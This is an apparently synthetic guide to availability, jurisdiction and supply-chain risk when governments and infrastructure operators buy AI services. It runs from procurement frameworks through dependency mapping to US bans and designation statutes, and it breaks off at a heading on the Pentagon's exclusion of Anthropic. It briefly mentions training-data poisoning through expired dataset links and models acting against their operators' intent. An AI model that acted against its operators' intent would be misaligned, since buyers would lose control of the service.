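# Assessing availability, jurisdiction and supply-chain risk when buying AI services for defence, police and critical infrastructure

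## What the three risk tests ask and how AI services are delivered

An AI service is a trained model together with the computers, software and staff that let a customer use it. Armed forces buy AI services to sort intelligence reports and plan logistics. Police forces use them to transcribe interviews and search case files, and operators of power grids, water systems and railways use them to forecast demand and schedule repairs. Few of these buyers train their own models, so most depend on a developer, and usually on a cloud company as well, for a service their staff may come to need at any hour.

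Buyers for defence, police and critical infrastructure already ask whether an outside service will be there when they need it, which governments have power over it, and whether someone could tamper with it or cut it off through its suppliers. Risk managers call these availability, jurisdiction and supply-chain risk. The methods for testing them were developed for ordinary software, data centres and cloud storage, and they apply unevenly to AI. Governments have begun to treat this as a national security problem. In June 2026, the UK Government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026) listed AI with shipbuilding, steel and energy infrastructure as a critical sector, on the grounds that without enough say over computing infrastructure the country "cannot guarantee the continuity of access required for national security".

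### The three tests

Availability is the share of time in which a service answers requests as specified. For example, an ambulance service's contract for dispatch software might require an answer within two seconds. If the software meets that limit for all but 43 minutes of a thirty-day month, its availability for the month is 99.9 per cent. Time when a screen takes a minute to load therefore counts as downtime, even if the server never stopped.

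Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over a supplier, its staff, its equipment or the data it holds. If a Danish hospital rents file storage from an American company that keeps the disks in Ireland, Danish, Irish and US authorities each have legal power over some part of the arrangement. Moving the disks to Denmark would, at most, remove Ireland's power. In a draft guide to checking suppliers, NIST (2024), the US government's standards institute, told buyers to look at who owns a company, its senior managers' ties to foreign governments, and laws that oblige it to share data or source code with a state's security services. Such laws can apply to companies that the state neither owns nor controls. Which laws count as foreign depends on the buyer, so a British police force has to consider American law just as an American agency would consider Chinese law.

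Supply-chain risk generally means the risk of harm through a supplier or its suppliers. Boyens, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, give the example of a manufacturer that runs short of critical parts because ransomware has hit a supplier three tiers down. The manufacturer has no contract with that supplier and may never have heard of it. US procurement statutes define the term more narrowly, for the purpose of excluding suppliers. The general meaning applies here unless otherwise stated.

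One event can fall under more than one test. When a government orders a supplier to stop serving customers abroad, the cause is jurisdiction and the effect on the customer is an outage. Keeping the tests separate is still useful because the remedies differ. A second data centre helps against a flood but not against an order that binds the company wherever its machines are.

### What the buyer is buying

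A model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Inference means running the model on a new request. A model version is a particular set of weights that the developer releases under a name or date.

What the user sees depends on more than the model version. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) list the components of a hypothetical system that summarises meetings. Besides the underlying model and its training data, they include any later training that specialised it, the documents it looks up while working, the standing instructions that the supplier places ahead of the user's request, and the software through which the user reaches it. A change to any of these may change the summaries. Two products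 built on the same model version can therefore behave quite differently, so a buyer's test of one does not cover the other.

### Five forms of delivery

The simplest arrangement is a hosted service run by the company that trained the model. The buyer's staff or software send requests to that company over a network and receive answers. The buyer installs almost nothing and sees little of the systems behind the service.

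Many organisations instead use the same models through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure, often because they already have a contract, a security approval and a billing arrangement with the cloud company. This puts the cloud company between the buyer and the developer. Either the cloud company or the developer can withdraw a model, and the terms of both may apply.

A dedicated government instance is a separate copy of a hosted service, reserved for public-sector customers. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, calls this a "gov cloud" and says suppliers typically set up separate infrastructure and staff for it. This separation limits who can access the data, but the supplier still runs the service.

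With a self-hosted model, the buyer holds the weights and runs them on computers it controls. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, and others license them privately. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the London defence institute RUSI, put the number of public models on the Hugging Face repository at over 2.5 million that February.

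The last form, AI embedded in another product, is the easiest to miss. Sheh and Geappen imagine a tablet for medical records that gains an AI-assisted keyboard in a routine update. The clinician may not notice that a model now suggests words. The hospital never decided to buy an AI service, so it did not run the three tests on the keyboard.

The table shows who usually controls the four things that matter most for those tests. Contracts vary, so the buyer should fill in a copy using the terms of its own contract.

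| Form of delivery | Weights | Computers | Logs of requests and answers | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the developer over a network | Developer | Developer, often on machines rented from a cloud company | Developer; the buyer has only what it records itself | Developer; the buyer may choose among versions still on offer |
| Through a cloud platform | Developer owns them; the cloud company usually hosts a copy | Cloud company | Cloud company and buyer; the developer's access depends on the terms | Developer makes new versions; the cloud company decides when to offer them |
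| Dedicated government instance | Developer or cloud company, inside a separate environment | Supplier, under government rules on location and staff | Supplier, inside that environment; the buyer's access depends on the contract | Supplier, subject to the government's rules on notice and review |
| Self-hosted | Buyer holds a copy, under the developer's licence | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, if the developer issues anything new |
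| Embedded in another product | Product vendor or a developer the buyer may not know | Vendor, its cloud company, or the buyer's own device | Vendor, and possibly the model's developer | Vendor, often inside an ordinary product update |

The closest official template for such a table is the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which divides security duties according to how much the customer rents. A customer that rents bare infrastructure secures its own operating systems and applications, while the cloud company secures the physical machines, the storage and the layer that divides them among customers. A customer that rents finished software is responsible for its data, its user accounts and the settings it can access, and the supplier secures the rest. DISA wrote these rules for cloud services in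 general, and they do not specify who may replace an AI model.

An organisation that self-hosts a model by loading downloaded weights onto rented cloud servers controls the version and most of the logs, but the cloud company can still switch off the machines. For the availability and jurisdiction tests, that buyer is closer to the second row of the table than to the fourth. One purchase can also combine several forms of delivery. For example, a police force may buy report-writing software whose vendor sends each request to a cloud platform, which runs a model from a developer the force has never dealt with. The force then needs an entry for each company in the chain.

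### The existing frameworks

The usual starting point for supplier risk is NIST Special Publication 800-161 (Boyens and colleagues). A buyer who follows it writes a strategy for the whole organisation, policies for its lines of work and a plan for each system, then assesses suppliers by threat, vulnerability and impact before deciding how to respond. Revision 1 dates from May 2022, with corrections of 1 November 2024, and NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* page listed no later revision on 12 November 2026. NIST wrote the guide for US federal agencies, but others may adopt it voluntarily. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve, so a military buyer should settle whether it applies before citing it.

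Procurement officers with less time can use a shorter companion, *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management* (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026), which reduces the minimum check on a supplier to five headings: foreign ownership, control or influence; provenance, meaning where the supplier works and where the product comes from; resilience; basic cyber practices; and the tiers of suppliers underneath. The guide's 2024 draft includes the question of whether several direct suppliers all rely on the same company further down. This is especially relevant to AI because competing developers may rent from the same cloud company. NIST has also made supply-chain planning more central. Under a June 2026 revision, announced in *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, the supply-chain plan is one of three plans for a system, alongside those for security and privacy.

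Continuity planning starts from the loss of a service, whatever its cause. In *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (NIST SP 800-34), Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010) have the buyer begin with an impact analysis, which identifies the tasks that depend on a system and the maximum tolerable downtime of each, meaning how long the task can go without the service before the harm is unacceptable. NIST relates that limit to two narrower targets, one for how quickly the system must be restored and one for how much recent data the organisation can tolerate losing. The buyer then arranges preventive measures, backups, an alternate site and replacement equipment, and tests the plan with the staff who would carry it out. The current version, Revision 1, was last updated in November 2010, before companies sold access to large language models.

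ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, addresses similar issues for any kind of organisation. It requires a standing management system so that the organisation can keep delivering at an "acceptable predefined capacity" during a disruption. The organisation must therefore decide beforehand what reduced level of service is acceptable. The edition in force dates from 2019 and was amended in 2024, according to the Serbian standards institute's *Security and resilience*. A third edition has reached committee draft, according to ISO's *Security and resilience*, so a tender should cite the edition by year.

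FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, lets many US agencies reuse the evidence from one assessment of a cloud service instead of each assessing it from scratch. Its rules changed in 2026, so older advice is now misleading. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that "certification" has replaced "authorization", and that Classes B, C and D have replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels, with Class A for pilots. The new rules bind everyone from 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The older certification route, Rev5, closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, but existing Rev5 certificates stay active until at least the end of 2028.

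FedRAMP said it changed the name because too many people, inside and outside government, mistakenly believed that its authorization meant the whole federal government had accepted the risk. An agency that finds an AI service on the FedRAMP list still has to read the evidence, decide whether the service suits its own system and issue its own authorization to operate. It should also confirm that the certificate covers the AI feature it wants, not just the platform around it.

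The Pentagon adds its own impact levels. Level 2 is for unclassified information outside the controlled categories, Level 4 for controlled unclassified information, Level 5 for controlled information that needs more protection, including information in unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 for classified information up to Secret. DISA merged Levels 1 and 3 into the others without renumbering. The programme manager chooses the level, selects a service that holds a provisional authorization for it, gets separate approval for the system being built, and records in the service agreement who secures what. The customer guide quoted above dates from January 2025; Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's page, lists the current release as version 1, release 6, of December 2025.

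At Levels 4 to 6, DISA requires that data and processing stay in the United States, its territories or other places under US jurisdiction, and that administrators be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons". This settles much of the jurisdiction test for an American buyer. If a European ministry is offered the same environment as proof of security, the rule is instead evidence of jurisdiction risk, because it guarantees that the service is subject to US law.

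The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is the one general US framework in this group written for AI. Its four functions are "map" (establishing what the system is for and what could go wrong), "measure" (analysing those risks), "manage" (acting on them) and "govern" (assigning responsibility for all of it). Use is voluntary. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, and the White House called for a revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so a buyer should check the edition before writing it into a tender. Sheh and Geappen observe that the framework deals mainly with one organisation using one system and mentions supply chains only in passing. This is a weakness for procurement, because a buyer can work through all four functions without learning who hosts the model.

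The European Union relies mainly on law. NIS2, Directive 2022/2555, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health, and member states had to write it into national law by October 2024. It makes senior management answerable for cyber risk and requires measures on supplier security and continuity. Organisations must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. NIS2 exempts public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement. It will therefore normally cover an electricity grid operator in the EU, but it will not cover the same country's army or police. The Commission proposed amendments in January 2026, and the national law in force is the one to check.

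The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems, examine whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. DORA also prescribes contract terms. Few defence or police buyers are subject to it, but they can borrow from its rules on supplier dependence, which are more concrete than those in most of the frameworks that do bind them.

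Britain relies more on guidance. Since June 2026, central government bodies planning certain AI purchases of £5 million or more have been expected to assess how critical the service is, how concentrated its market is and what would happen if supply were lost. The categories covered include AI hardware, AI in critical national infrastructure and AI that handles sensitive personal data. Buyers are also expected to consult the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology early. The UK Government counts estimated pay-per-use spending over the life of the contract towards the threshold, because suppliers often charge for AI by volume and a small pilot can grow past £5 million without a new tender. The guidance does not formally cover police forces, but they may choose to follow it.

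### Five assumptions behind the frameworks

These frameworks come from different decades and legal systems, but they rely to varying degrees on the same five assumptions, all of which are reasonable for a payroll system.

One assumption is that a buyer can list a product's components. Beykou explains that a software bill of materials, an inventory of the parts in a program, helps buyers find their exposure sooner. This works because a faulty software library has a name and a version number, and any program that includes that version also includes the fault. A model's weights can't be divided into identifiable parts in this way. A list may name the datasets used to train a model without showing what the model learned from them, and Sheh and Geappen add that risks from separate suppliers can combine in an AI system in ways that are hard to deduce. AI bills of materials extend the inventory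 but do not remove this difficulty.

Approval schemes also assume that the product stays the same between releases, or at least that the supplier announces any change that matters. Under new US rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a supplier planning a "transformative" change, such as a new AI capability that treats federal data differently, must give notice 30 business days ahead. Adding a model to an already approved AI service, without exposing federal data to new services, counts as "adaptive", and the supplier can report it up to 10 business days after finishing. The old model may remain available, but if the supplier's software chooses which model answers a request, an agency could rely on the new model for two weeks before being told, without the supplier breaking the rules.

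Continuity plans are designed for visible failures. The activation criteria, notification procedures and outage assessment in SP 800-34 are used only after someone notices that something has stopped. The NIS2 reporting clock likewise starts when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. Sheh and Geappen list silent degradation as one way their meeting summariser could fail. The summaries still arrive on time and in good English, but they leave out more than they did last month, which doesn't trigger an alarm in an ordinary monitoring system.

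The same plans depend on a substitute doing the same job. A database restored from backup returns the same records, and software runs as before on a replacement server of the same specification. But a second AI model will often answer the same request differently, and the buyer's instructions, test results and staff habits were all developed around the first model. A standby model may therefore be unfit for the task even if it starts within seconds.

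Finally, the frameworks cover harm from an adversary or an accident. Among the six worked scenarios in SP 800-161, foreign control of a supplier, counterfeit telecommunications parts, industrial espionage and the insertion of malicious code involve somebody with a motive, while unintentional compromise and vulnerable reused components are accidents. None of the six headings fits a supplier that openly declines a task because its usage policy, the contractual list of what customers may not do with the model, forbids it. There is also no obvious place for a model that carries out an instruction in a way its operators never intended, when nobody has attacked it and the machines it runs on are working properly.

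## Listing what the service depends on and what its loss would cost

Before running any of the three tests, a buyer needs to list the companies the service depends on and rank its uses of the service by importance. Otherwise, it will assess only its direct supplier and won't know how serious a four-hour outage would be.

### Tracing one service through its layers

Building the list is easiest when it starts from one task and works outwards. The police force mentioned earlier uses report-writing software that relies on a model in the cloud. An officer dictates some notes, the software looks up the case record, and the model turns the two into a draft. Nine layers have to work before the officer sees that draft. They include safety filters, which are programs (often small models themselves) that block certain requests or answers, and a gateway, which checks who is asking, enforces usage limits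 and passes the request to a model. The software vendor is the integrator here, meaning the company that assembles the model, its instructions and its connections into a product.

| Layer | What the buyer can usually find out | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Make and generation; rarely how much spare capacity exists | Cloud company, or the hardware supplier if the buyer self-hosts |
| Data centre | Region, sometimes the site, and whether another site can take over | Cloud company's documents and contract |
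| Cloud | Which company, and which of its services the product needs | Integrator |
| Model developer | Name, model version, planned retirement date, published test results | Developer's documentation; the integrator confirms the version in use |
| Safety filters | Who runs them and what happens to a blocked request; seldom the exact rules | Developer, cloud company and integrator, since each may add its own |
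| Gateway | Who runs it, its usage limits, and whether it can switch models by itself | Integrator, or the buyer's own IT department |
| Integrator | Standing instructions, settings, support hours, financial health | The integrator, and public company records |
| Connected tools | Which other products the service reads from or acts in | Integrator, and each tool's own status page |
| Data sources | Which records the model looks up, who maintains them, how current they are | Usually the buyer's own departments |

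Answers become less detailed towards the top of the table. Sheh and Geappen observe that most developers of large general-purpose models take a "trust us" approach and allow little or no tracing of their own suppliers. When a company declines to answer, the buyer should write "unknown" in the list, with the date and the name of whoever declined, because an empty cell is easily mistaken for a layer without risk. For the lower layers, testing is often better than asking. IT staff can block each outside connection in turn in a test copy of the software and note what stops working. This may reveal a login service or licence check that nobody mentioned.

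Sheh and Geappen's taxonomy, presented at a symposium in November 2025, is useful for checking that the list is complete. It divides the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, each with its own roles. Data has creators, hosts, aggregators and users. Models have creators, hosts and users, while programs and infrastructure each have developers, integrators, hosts and users. A company may fill several roles or share one with other companies. The taxonomy separates these roles because a single brand name can hide them. For instance, the aggregator of a large training dataset may publish only links to web pages that other people host. If one of those addresses expires, an attacker can register it and change the content used to train the next model.

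The paper uses the example of a hospital buying a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital negotiates with the integrator, but it also has to assess whoever develops and hosts the program. It needs the name and version of the underlying model so that it can watch for reported problems. Once the chatbot starts reading admissions records, the hospital becomes a creator of data in its own supply chain, and errors in those records become a risk to the service. Sheh and Geappen also imagine that the chatbot normally uses a specialised medical model and silently switches to a general one when the medical model is down. They suggest that the hospital forbid this and require the chatbot to show clearly when it is running without the medical model. A police force should also ask whether its gateway silently switches models when one is down.

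A buyer can use the taxonomy to work out whom to ask, but not to judge how likely each company is to fail or how hard it would be to replace. Sheh and Geappen leave for future work whether the taxonomy helps buyers in practice.

### A dependency through a second supplier

Connected tools are easy to leave off the list because the buyer often owns them already. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, reach a customer's Microsoft mail, calendar and files through a connector, which is software that passes requests between the model and another product. In November 2026, a fault at Microsoft disrupted this connector for about a day. Anthropic (2026) recorded that the connector's mail, calendar and search tools returned errors for many requests from 16:03 UTC on 12 November to 16:40 UTC on 13 November. Claude also had its own fault on 13 November, which degraded connectors for part of the day,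 so a buyer adding up the losses has to count the two separately.

Customers could not see the cause of the outage. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary account. A July update to the Microsoft 365 gateway servers contained a defect that exhausted a server's processor and memory under heavy load. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they concentrated on weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones. In November, traffic from Teams shifted onto the same gateways while nearly 14 per cent of their capacity was out of service. Each server that failed passed its traffic to the next, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent were unresponsive. The preliminary account attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, but Microsoft's report of 20 November attributed it to planned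 maintenance (Microsoft, 2026).

No buyer could have found that defect, since Microsoft itself had not, but a dependency list shows which services will fail together. Anthropic posted its first notice almost two hours after the errors began and took another 42 minutes to say that an upstream provider was responsible. A control room with Microsoft 365 on its list could have checked Microsoft's status page at once. It would also have known that a second copy of Claude would not help. Microsoft's assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was also affected, so a buyer who kept it as the standby for Claude's mail tools could have lost both. That risk is one for the fallback plan to address.

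The fault also shows why the list should describe whole tasks. On 17 November, Anthropic's status page had summary lines for its website, its programming interface and several other products, but none for connectors. A buyer who checked only those lines would have missed that Claude could not open anyone's email, which was reported in the incident log.

### What public records add

Where suppliers won't answer, public sources can provide some of the missing information. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched Google for the partnerships, deals and investments of 36 model developers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations from more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. The full dataset covers about 9,700 organisations.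 Removing those that appear only once or twice, and links that were unclear or had ended, left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Anyone can search the data by company and date.

To measure concentration, they calculated what share of the established links between companies belonged to the best-connected tenth of companies. They also computed a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's share. Dividing 1 by this index gives a figure that is easier to interpret, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

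| Type of link | Companies | Share held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Supply of goods or services | 1,705 | 79.2% | 39.7 |
| AI chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| AI data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links overall. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC scores highest on how far upstream an organisation sits as a supplier, and the US military and US federal agencies score among the lowest. This is roughly what one would expect, but it means that a defence buyer has many layers of suppliers above it that it never deals with.

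These figures count reported relationships, not money or computing power, so a much-publicised partnership counts as much as a contract that keeps a service running. The five best-connected companies were all among the 36 starting points, which partly explains their position. TSMC was not, so its place at the top is more persuasive. Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration, and they conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their three measures support this, but the third, the equivalent number of equal companies, trended upwards, which indicates falling concentration.

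For an individual buyer, coverage matters more than any of the averages. The searches were in English, run as if from San Francisco, and could not get past paywalls. Private contracts don't appear. About 80 per cent of the links are each supported by only one document. Of 50 relationships checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, four could no longer be checked and one had the wrong status. Outdated entries are a bigger problem than inaccurate ones. Because each entry reflects the date of its source, one gives Microsoft exclusive access to OpenAI's technology while another has OpenAI offering its models through Google Cloud.

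A buyer can use the data to decide what to ask suppliers, but it can't confirm the answers. For example, one entry describes IBM as renting models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger model. A ministry with an application built by IBM could ask whether that application uses a rented OpenAI model. If a search of the data finds nothing, the entry on the dependency list should stay "unknown".

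Few buyers can do anything about the chip layer. Sheh and Geappen cite research for the Bank for International Settlements that found few alternatives to Nvidia, which relies on TSMC. Unless the buyer self-hosts and will need replacement hardware, it can record this dependency and focus on the layers where it has a choice.

### AI that arrives inside products already bought

A dependency list can also go out of date without anyone buying anything. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot's model suppliers changed repeatedly within a year. On 8 December 2025 a new setting appeared for administrators, and on 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor, meaning a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft turned the Anthropic models on by default for most commercial customers, but left them off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade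 Association, and did not offer them in its government clouds. According to *Data Risks* (Berry, 2026), Anthropic processes this data mostly in Amazon and Google data centres. An organisation that has signed a contract only with Microsoft could therefore also depend on two of Microsoft's main competitors.

Microsoft has a separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint in the EU, EFTA and the UK. According to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a repost of a notice to administrators, Anthropic's processing for Excel and PowerPoint would take place outside the EU Data Boundary from 4 May 2026 for customers who kept the default. The boundary is Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within the region. For editing documents in Word, however, Microsoft's *MC1296489* listed the default in those regions as off. Directions on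 Microsoft (2026) reported that on 24 July Microsoft enabled OpenAI-run models for eligible commercial customers. These models run on OpenAI's own infrastructure. An administrator therefore had to know the region, the application and the month to tell which companies might process a given document.

A utility that sends its suppliers a questionnaire every November could have received an accurate answer from Microsoft in 2025 and still had a list that omitted Anthropic, Amazon, Google and OpenAI's own infrastructure for most of the following year. Questionnaires also usually go to a supplier's sales staff, who describe the product as sold, while news of a changed default goes to the customer's IT administrators, who may not know that procurement keeps a list. Existing rules don't reliably close the gap either. British cyber requirements for defence and critical infrastructure only partly cover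 third-party models, according to Beykou's commentary for RUSI.

The same thing can happen in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and valves. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Australian, British, German and other partners, notes that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies or balance loads. An engineer who replaces a worn-out controller may install one of these models without thinking of it as AI.

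"Do you use AI?" is a poor question to put to a supplier, because the answer depends on what the person replying counts as AI. These work better, and they should go to every software and equipment supplier, including those that don't sell AI:

- Which features, including any we have not switched on, send our data to a trained model or run one on our equipment?
- Who developed each model, who runs it, and on whose computers?
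- Which of these features are on by default, and where is the setting that turns them off?
- How many days before you add or replace a model will you tell us, and whom will you tell?
- What stops working if we refuse?

The last question matters because refusal can limit what the service offers. Microsoft warns that customers who turn Anthropic off may lose access to some features. Between questionnaires, one named person should read the administrators' notices and compare the supplier's list of subprocessors with last month's copy. Microsoft keeps its list in an online portal for customers. The contract can require the supplier to give notice, and flow-down clauses can extend that duty to the supplier's own suppliers.

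### Ranking uses by consequence

To decide how much a failure of any listed dependency matters, the buyer has to consider both the loss of the service and a wrong answer from it. Existing definitions tend to cover one or the other. Maximum tolerable downtime, from NIST's continuity guide, covers loss of the service, while Sheh and Geappen call an application critical if an incorrect decision could seriously harm public health, life or property. The scale below combines the two. Its time limits are working values, not taken from any standard, and a buyer should replace them with figures from its own impact analysis.

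| Tier | Maximum tolerable downtime | Reversibility of a wrong answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | None: someone may die or equipment may be destroyed | Summarising emergency calls for a dispatcher |
| 2 | 4 hours | Partial, or only at great cost | Sorting intelligence reports during an operation |
| 3 | 3 days | Full, if staff check the answer before acting on it | Transcribing interviews for a case file |
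| 4 | 2 weeks | Full, at the cost of redoing the work | Drafting a recruitment leaflet |

To set the downtime, the buyer should ask the people who do the job what would happen after an hour, a shift and a week without the service, assuming the outage comes at the worst plausible moment. A grid operator might manage without its demand forecast for a day in May but not during a January storm. To judge reversibility, the buyer should ask how long it would take to notice an error and what people would have done by then. An interview transcript belongs in tier 3 only while somebody compares it with the recording, and in a higher tier if a prosecutor relies on it unchecked.

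The two columns won't always give the same tier. Scheduling aircraft maintenance, one of Sheh and Geappen's examples of a critical application, can probably wait a few days, but a missed inspection could bring down an aircraft. The buyer should assign the stricter tier but record both values, because they need different remedies. If the service can be down only briefly, the buyer has a reason to pay for a standby. Where the main danger is a wrong answer, an untested standby may be worse than an outage, and it is often safer to stop and have the engineers do the schedule by hand.

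The table of AI uses in CISA's guidance is a reasonable place for infrastructure operators to find the uses they need to rank. The table follows the Purdue model, which arranges an industrial site in levels from sensors and valves (level 0) up to the business network (levels 4 and 5). Predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3 and large language models of levels 4 and 5. How close a use is to the equipment is only a rough guide to how much harm its failure could do. For example, the guidance places threat detection for industrial systems at levels 4 and 5, and a missed intrusion could do more damage than a faulty quality check on one production line.

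Buyers need to rank each use separately because one model can have uses in several tiers. The police force in the example might use the same model, under the same contract, to draft leaflets, transcribe interviews and summarise emergency calls. If it rates the whole product as tier 4, the dispatchers have no protection. If it rates everything as tier 1, it pays for 15-minute recovery even for drafting leaflets, and may conclude that no supplier is good enough. Ranking by use lets it buy the service for tiers 3 and 4 and leave emergency calls to staff until a supplier can meet the stricter requirement.

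A use can also change tier after the purchase. Staff who use the model to write leaflets may start pasting in call notes on a busy night. Even when the task stays the same, the tolerable downtime can shrink. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, so an estimate made in the year of purchase may become too generous. The buyer can check it by switching the service off for a planned shift, with extra staff on hand, and timing how long the work takes.

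## Checking whether the law excludes the supplier

After listing the dependencies, the buyer can check whether the law excludes any company on the list. This check comes before the three risk tests because it is quick and a failure makes those tests unnecessary. A contractor can't use a banned model on a Pentagon contract, however good the supplier's uptime record.

The same model might be unlawful on an American missile programme but lawful in the payroll office of the company building the missile and at a Danish waterworks. The buyer should therefore record a pass or fail for each use, with the legal provision and the date of the check. Some laws ban all AI from a named developer or country. Others let officials designate a supplier as a risk, and these designations are harder to predict because they depend on the officials' judgement.

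### Bans by origin

The main American ban of this kind is section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to keep AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, out of its systems and devices. It also bars contractors from using such AI to perform Pentagon contracts.

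The section also applies to developers tied to "covered nations", which in US defence procurement law means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This part is harder to apply because it depends on who owns or controls the developer and on Pentagon guidance. A contractor that wants to use Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, should ask its contracting officer for the current guidance and keep the written reply. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for limited purposes, including research and testing. A laboratory with a waiver to test a DeepSeek model for weaknesses should not assume that it may also use the model to write its reports.

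Section 1532 does not cover a US police department or water company unless it works for the Pentagon, but states have their own rules. Texas and New York both barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

Other governments have used different legal tools. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. In February Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems, and in July the Czech government barred DeepSeek from state administration. A British buyer should check the debarment list under the Procurement Act 2023, to which a minister can add a supplier that threatens national security. Defence buyers in the EU have wider discretion under Directive 2009/81/EC, which member states have written into national law. They may reject a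 bidder that lacks the reliability needed to rule out risks to the state's security, and may rely on secret intelligence to do so.

All these rules are easy to apply to DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China. The meaning of "origin" is less clear when a buyer downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own computers. An order about data processing doesn't cover a copy on a disconnected machine, because no data leaves the building. Section 1532 depends on who developed the AI, so the computer's location makes no difference.

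Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, makes it unclear who the developer is. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had fine-tuned to answer questions censored in China. Most of what R1 1776's weights encode still came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek has also done the reverse, publishing versions of Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on answers generated by R1. The table gives a cautious reading of such cases, and lawyers could argue some of the entries either way.

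| Model | Ban on a developer's AI, such as section 1532 | Order against a company's data processing, such as Italy's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or hosted service | Fail | Fail |
| DeepSeek's weights on the buyer's own disconnected computers | Fail | Pass |
| DeepSeek's weights, fine-tuned and hosted by an American company | Treat as a fail unless the authority confirms otherwise in writing | Pass, if no data reaches DeepSeek |
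| Llama weights that DeepSeek fine-tuned, run by the buyer | Fail | Pass |
| A Western model trained partly on a Chinese model's answers | Unclear; ask the authority | Pass |

Caution makes sense here because a contractor that guesses wrong may have to remove the model from finished work, whereas asking first delays it by a few weeks. To place the service in the table, the buyer needs the model's lineage, meaning the base model, each later round of training, and who carried it out. If the vendor won't disclose the lineage, a buyer doing Pentagon work should record a fail. A pass is not evidence that the model is safe, which is a matter for technical evaluations.

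### The two designation statutes

A designation is a formal US government finding that a supplier is a supply-chain risk, in the narrower statutory sense of that term. It allows the supplier to be excluded from certain contracts. The table lists the two statutes that authorise designations, as described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

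| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
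| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Safeguards | Consultation with procurement officials, a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, and notice to Congress explaining which lesser measures officials considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, beforehand unless national security is urgently at stake |
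| Scope | National security systems, and information technology bought for inclusion in them | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Review | Federal district court, under general administrative law | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Neither statute lets an official ban a company from the whole economy. Under section 3252, the Secretary cannot stop other agencies from using a supplier or make defence contractors end unrelated business with it. The rule also does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. Much of the Anthropic litigation depended on seemingly small differences in wording. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the risk under the older law as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists,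 or other hostile elements".

### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

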